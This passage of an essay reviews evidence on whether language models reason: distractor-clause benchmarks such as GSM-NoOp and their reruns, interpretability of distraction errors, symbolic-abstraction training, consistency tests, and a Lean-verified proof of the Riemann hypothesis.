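Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that a person with scratch paper would rarely make a mistake on sums like these. That belief concerns calculation errors and is not evidence of how people respond to misleading details.

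Research on schoolchildren gives some reason for doubt. In the best-known example, the "age of the captain", researchers in Grenoble around 1980 told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six used the numbers to produce an age. They had apparently learned that a maths problem has an answer and that you get it by using the numbers given. This is much like the habit that the paper attributes to language models.

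Unlike the kiwi problem in GSM-NoOp, the captain problem has no answer, so the pupils had to reject the whole question rather than just leave out one number. They were also very young. Their mistakes show that people can fall into the same habit, but not how often an older child or an adult would subtract the kiwis.

Psychologists have studied irrelevant numbers more directly. *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math* (2024) cites a 1999 study by Pasolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto on working memory and "intrusions of irrelevant information" in poor problem solvers. Irrelevant details are evidently a recognised difficulty for some pupils, so it is risky to treat failure on such problems as proof that the solver can't reason. That doesn't mean the wrong answers come from a sensible reading of the question.

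There are also anecdotes on both sides. One reader of the news coverage commented that they might discard the small kiwis too, precisely because they were reasoning. Such comments show that some people interpret the problem this way, but they don't show that the interpretation is common.

### The rerun with filtered remarks

The March 2026 rerun, posted on an online forum, covered GSM-NoOp. It tested GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had released the GSM-Symbolic questions but not GSM-NoOp, so new remarks had to be written for the rerun.

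The researchers started with 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a remark for each one, using the paper's printed examples as a guide. Removing malformed results left 945 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labelled each remark as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. For the main analysis, the researchers kept only the 117 questions, or 12 percent, whose remarks GPT-5.5 labelled truly irrelevant. The tested models received the same kind of 8-shot prompt as in the original study.

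On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell by almost exactly as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o had lost about 32 points. On the 117 filtered questions, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The authors concluded that it had been reasonable for the models to treat the added information as possibly relevant.

A sample of 117 questions is too small to rule out a modest effect. For a model that gets 95 percent of them right, the standard error is about 2 points, so a real drop of 4 points could easily be missed. But a drop of 32 points would have added about 37 wrong answers, and the rerun clearly rules that out for these questions.

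The filter is a bigger problem than the sample size. GPT-5.5 accepted 12 percent of the remarks and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36 percent. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, accuracy did not measurably fall under either model's labels. The more lenient labels give a test of about 340 questions, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5 being unusually strict.

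However, both auditors are language models and may share the weaknesses of the models being tested. Suppose the auditors and a tested model all wrongly treat last year's prices as relevant to this year's bill. The auditors would label a remark about those prices as ambiguous, and the tested model would get the question wrong. The filter would then remove the questions that reveal this failure.

The rerun's published examples suggest this may have happened to some extent. In one rejected remark, three of a player's basketball shots were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change the answer. But the filter also rejected a remark that an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, while accepting one about unpaid days off in an earlier month. Both describe the past, and a careful reader could ignore either. The rejected price remark closely resembles the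 one in Liam's question, where the conversational objection is weak.

Some of the accepted remarks were still reasonable tests. One offered a 15 percent discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer. A model that turned every discount into a multiplication would get this question wrong. The near-zero drop on the filtered questions therefore counts against the broadest version of the paper's explanation, that models convert statements into operations without regard to their meaning.

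### Remarks chosen by hand

A second reconstruction found a substantial drop even though people had checked the remarks. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, had Claude Opus 4.7 propose three remarks for each GSM-Symbolic template, then chose by hand one that did not affect the calculation but was plausible enough to distract. They also checked a random sample of the finished questions.

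For comparison, they wrote neutral clauses that used the same numbers only to describe something, and others with no numbers. All models could write out their working but were given no solved examples. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with each change, compared with GSM-Symbolic. The P1 column is for a clause that adds a necessary step.

| Model | Neutral clause, no number | Neutral clause, same number | P1 | Distracting remark |
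|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 15.6 |

These models had more trouble ignoring a tempting remark than carrying out an extra step. The length of the question explains little of the drop in accuracy, and an unused number by itself explains only a small part. However, Gemma-2-9B lost about 30 points in this test, compared with about 57 in the original paper. The remarks in this test were better, which may explain some of the difference, but the prompts also differed.

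Both reconstructions indicate that models respond to what a remark means and not just to its presence. Their results differ on whether a remark can be irrelevant and still cause many errors. The age of the models is unlikely to fully explain this difference, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both date from 2024. The choice of remarks probably matters more. Qu and Gomes selected remarks that were likely to distract, while the March 2026 rerun excluded any that a solver might plausibly use, so each method favoured its own result. Both teams published their questions, so other researchers could now test people on them.

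Qu and Gomes also looked for the source of the errors inside Llama-3.3-70B, which processes text in 80 layers. They took questions that the model got right with a neutral clause but wrong with a distracting remark. While the model processed the distracting version, they replaced its internal representation of the question, one layer at a time, with the representation from the neutral version. Up to layer 22, the replacement fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, it had almost no effect. Separate experiments with P1 had suggested that the model determines which operations to use between those layers.

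The remark therefore seems to change which operations the model chooses, rather than its basic grasp of the story or its arithmetic. The printed replies fit this, since their sums are correct. The choice may still be reasonable, because a person who decided that small kiwis don't count would also do a different calculation.

The model was often capable of getting the right answer despite the remark. Qu and Gomes identified 134 attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the text, whose response to the remark pushed the model away from using it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51 percent of the wrong answers, while doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads from other layers corrected 19 percent. They interpret the failure as a local fault in planning rather than "a global breakdown of reasoning". However, doubling the heads that pushed the model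 towards the remark also corrected 33 percent of the wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't locate the fault precisely.

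## How stronger and newer models performed

The statistical reanalyses mostly concerned small open models. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models, and the three strongest lost little or no accuracy when only names and numbers changed. These are their scores in percent:

| Model | 100 originals | GSM-Symbolic | P2 | GSM-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
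| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The largest drop on the variants was 3.3 points, by o1-preview. This is about 1.7 times the standard error of its score on the original questions, so it could be due to chance.

The scores on P2, the version with two added clauses, are harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The open models' scores fell steeply on longer problems, but o1-preview scored 92.7 on GSM-Symbolic, 95.4 with one added clause and 94.0 with two. The paper treats a steep fall as evidence of pattern matching, and by that reasoning o1-preview's nearly constant scores should count as evidence against it.

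GSM-Symbolic acknowledges in an appendix that o1-preview is robust at every level of difficulty, and suggests that better training data and later training may explain this. Yet the same appendix concludes from fine-tuning Phi-3.5 that more training data won't improve reasoning. Both could be true if the kind of training matters more than the amount, but then the weakness is in particular models rather than in language models generally.

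Mirzadeh and colleagues put more weight on GSM-NoOp, and argue that the o1 models "still share similar limitations with the open models". GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on GSM-NoOp than on GSM-Symbolic, o1-mini 28 points lower and o1-preview 15. The paper also says that newer models declined more than older ones, but the weakest models had few points to lose. Gemma-2b, for example, fell only from 8.2 to 4.7. Among models that could solve the GSM-Symbolic problems, the stronger ones kept more of their accuracy. Phi-3-mini kept 22 percent, GPT-4o 66 percent and o1-preview 83 percent. Some of o1-preview's errors may also be defensible readings of the problems, as with the donated bread.

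The leading models scored so high in 2024 that GSM-Symbolic is now of little use for measuring them, and newer models may have trained on its published questions. Later researchers have mostly used its idea of altering questions in other ways, by training small models to answer correctly despite such changes or by altering other problems.

### Training models to use variables

Apple's own researchers tried to repair the weakness. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), including *GSM-Symbolic* co-author Samy Bengio, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to turn a problem into symbols before solving it.

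The method first uses a separate language model to replace the numbers in a problem with symbols. In a problem about Jung's age, which depends on how much older Jung is than Li, the numbers 12 and 2 become "in0" and "in1". The trained model then writes a solution in those symbols, here a simple addition. A short script extracts the equations, and an equation solver puts the numbers back in and calculates the answer.

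To teach the second step, Gao and colleagues rewrote solutions from the GSM8K training set in symbols and trained the models to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. They rewarded the right final answer and closeness to the expected symbolic solution. The second reward gave partial credit for nearly correct solutions and equalled a fixed maximum times 1 − *d*/*L*, where *d* is the number of edits needed to turn the model's solution into the expected one and *L* is the length of the longer of the two.

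The strongest model they tested was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column of the table comes from GSM-Plus, another altered version of GSM8K, which adds a useless condition on the same topic to each of the 1,319 test questions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | 100 originals | GSM-Symbolic | GSM8K | GSM-Plus with a useless condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-shot prompt | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 76.3 |
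| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.0 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 81.5 |
| AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 |
| AbstRaL without outside tools | 91.0 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 81.8 |

Training with AbstRaL cut the drop in score between the original questions and the variants from 7.3 points to 0.8, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score on the originals. Gao and colleagues suggest that the training made the model depend less on published numbers it had already seen. After the training, the model also got 35 GSM8K questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, in one case because it read "go up to" as "go up by". The improvement is clearer for Llama-3.1-8B, whose score on the originals stayed at 87.0 while its GSM-Symbolic score rose from 82.4 to 86.2.

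The test with useless conditions gives firmer evidence, because it compares 1,319 questions on each side. Adding these conditions lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.5 points with the ordinary prompt and by 6.9 points after AbstRaL. Most of this improvement depended on the solution format, in which the model first lists the sub-questions and then quotes the conditions it needs for each. Without that format, the score fell to 66.8, even though the model still used symbols. Planning which facts to use seems to have helped more on this test than abstraction did.

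These results don't fully support either side. They support Marcus's view that working with variables makes a system more reliable, and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems left accuracy 7.9 points lower on the variants. But the version without tools, in which the language model did every step itself with a separate prompt for each, did almost as well as the full one. An ordinary neural network had therefore learned most of the skill without any built-in symbolic components.

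### Distraction in newer models

In the 2026 rerun of GSM-NoOp, the accuracy of GPT-4o and two Claude models barely dropped once the ambiguous remarks were filtered out. Other tests of newer models had more mixed results.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of the 100 original questions. Some add irrelevant but plausible sentences, at five levels of severity, and others contain paraphrases, typing errors or contradictory instructions. All of these keep the original numbers, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in performance. A separate group of questions has no answer, and the model is supposed to point that out. Golsefid tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft's small phi4-mini.

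A model "collapses" in this study when its accuracy falls below 80 percent of its starting score. GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems contained extra context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. This suggests that some newer models have largely overcome the problem, but a model can lose up to a fifth of its starting score without collapsing. For example, o1-preview scored 96.0 on the originals and 77.4 on GSM-NoOp, which would not count as a collapse because the cutoff would be 76.8. The study also used a language model to judge whether the added sentences were irrelevant, which raises the same doubt as the filter in the 2026 rerun.

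All four models' accuracy fell sharply when the question came with conflicting instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or a command to ignore the task. Those failures have more to do with which instructions a model should follow than with its ability to do the arithmetic. The unanswerable questions are closer to the paper's concern. The models reliably noticed missing information, but when a premise was impossible they tended to calculate an answer anyway, as the pupils in Grenoble did when asked for the captain's age.

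Long reasoning may not protect a model from distraction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy by as much as it did for models with no reasoning mode. In the Apple paper, by contrast, o1-preview lost about half as many points as GPT-4o. The economics study did not test the same model with reasoning on and off, so other differences between the models could hide a benefit of reasoning. Still, it is a reason not to assume that reasoning models have solved the problem in subjects less familiar than school maths.

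Newer models also show some instability on harder maths. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists examples of competition problems in which small changes lowered their accuracy. GPT-5.2 fell from 100 percent to 60 percent on one problem after rephrasing, and Qwen3.5 fell from 60 percent to 20 percent on another when only names changed. These are selected examples, four of them from the same problem, and the round percentages suggest about ten attempts each. With ten attempts, a fall from ten right answers to six would have a p-value of about 0.09. The examples show where to look for fragile reasoning, but they are weak evidence of how common it is.

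### Being right every time

Mirzadeh and colleagues criticized models for inconsistent scores, and *Alice in Wonderland*, by Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, tests consistency most directly. Mirzadeh and colleagues had cited the study's 2024 version, and it appeared in TMLR in January 2026. Its test question is how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Nezhurina and colleagues changed the numbers, asked each version many times, and found that accuracy varied widely between versions that need the same reasoning.

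This design avoids two weaknesses of GSM-Symbolic. The numbers are so small that arithmetic errors aren't a plausible explanation for wrong answers, and repeated attempts distinguish real differences between versions from chance. The results support the concern about consistency, though only for a narrow family of problems.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (July 2025) tests models on "unpuzzles", which are well-known puzzles changed so that the answer becomes trivial. Models often solved the famous version and failed the trivial one, apparently because they reproduced the solution they remembered. These failures are better evidence of pattern matching than a small drop in accuracy on variants, because the wrong answers show which pattern the model followed. But unlike GSM-Symbolic, which measures whether a model ignores a difference, this test alters the problem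 itself and measures whether the model notices.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four, a seed question and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest by this stricter measure, at 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

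Much of that gap would appear even if the models' errors were independent. A model that is right 97 percent of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time, and longer runs less often. The fall to 86 therefore shows that the models make occasional errors on easy questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them unsupervised, but it doesn't show that changes of wording confuse them.

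The exam is also a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Visual perception tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, also account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text. The result supports the paper's general point that a single score hides unreliability, but most of the failures are of a kind that GSM-Symbolic did not test.

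### The Illusion of Thinking

By then the argument had moved to another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), whose authors include Mirzadeh and Farajtabar. The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, and giving them the algorithm hardly helped.

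Marcus immediately endorsed the later paper and quoted a message from Mirzadeh, who wrote that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh argued that a model given the algorithm only has to follow the steps. Checking whether it can do so is a fair test of formal reasoning as this dispute defines it, and GSM-Symbolic included no comparable test.

Critics again objected to the design. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767, and a model that has to write out every move can reach its output limit. Alex Lawsen also pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models scored zero for not solving them. These problems make the point of collapse hard to interpret, much as the number ranges and ambiguous remarks had done for the 2024 results. They don't explain every failure, however, since some models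 went wrong well before they reached their output limits.

### Computer-checked proofs

A much harder test of the broad claim that language models can't reason came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to verify each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians checked it with several programs.

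Aaronson (2026) is titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name from 2021 for systems that recombine text without understanding it. The title was ironic, but enough readers took it literally that Aaronson added a note.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent "employs logical steps" to reach a novel goal. They stress novelty because it separates reasoning from memorization. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean confirms that the steps are logical, so the result meets the definition unless another part of the system deserves the credit.

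A defender of the paper could reply that the proof recombines familiar steps. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But mathematicians also build on known results. If pattern matching includes arranging known steps into a proof nobody had found, it no longer contrasts with reasoning.

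In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that current AI could not have produced it alone and that part of the credit belongs elsewhere. Alpöge guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean, which Marcus describes as "a special-purpose symbolic AI solving system", and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean.

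The point about guidance applies more to this proof than to the autumn's results in general. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine comparison of Alpöge's method with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt.

The point about Lean is stronger. A proof checker is a symbolic system in exactly the sense of Marcus's 2024 essay, and Claude combined with Lean is a fair example of the neurosymbolic AI he called for there. Lean rejects faulty steps and the model can then try again, so a system that reasons well only some of the time can still produce a flawless proof. The proof therefore gives little evidence of how consistently Claude applies rules, which is what the GSM-Symbolic experiments tested.

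Even so, Lean can fill in only some routine steps of an argument. Somebody or something had to propose the rest, and an unguided search would never have found a proof this long. The model evidently contributed much valid reasoning, even if it also made errors that nobody outside has seen. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", which Mirzadeh and colleagues kept in the abstract of their revised paper. However, that hypothesis was about the models of 2024, and it could have been right about them.

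De Toffoli and Duede object to the proofs on different grounds. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code meet neither requirement. Their objection is about what mathematics is for, and a proof can fail their standard even if the system that found it reasoned perfectly.

Marcus also doubts that the success will carry over to other fields, because formal checking, which is straightforward in maths, is difficult elsewhere. It can be difficult even in school maths. In the kiwi question, Lean can confirm that 44 + 58 + 83 is 185, but not whether the five small kiwis should have been subtracted.
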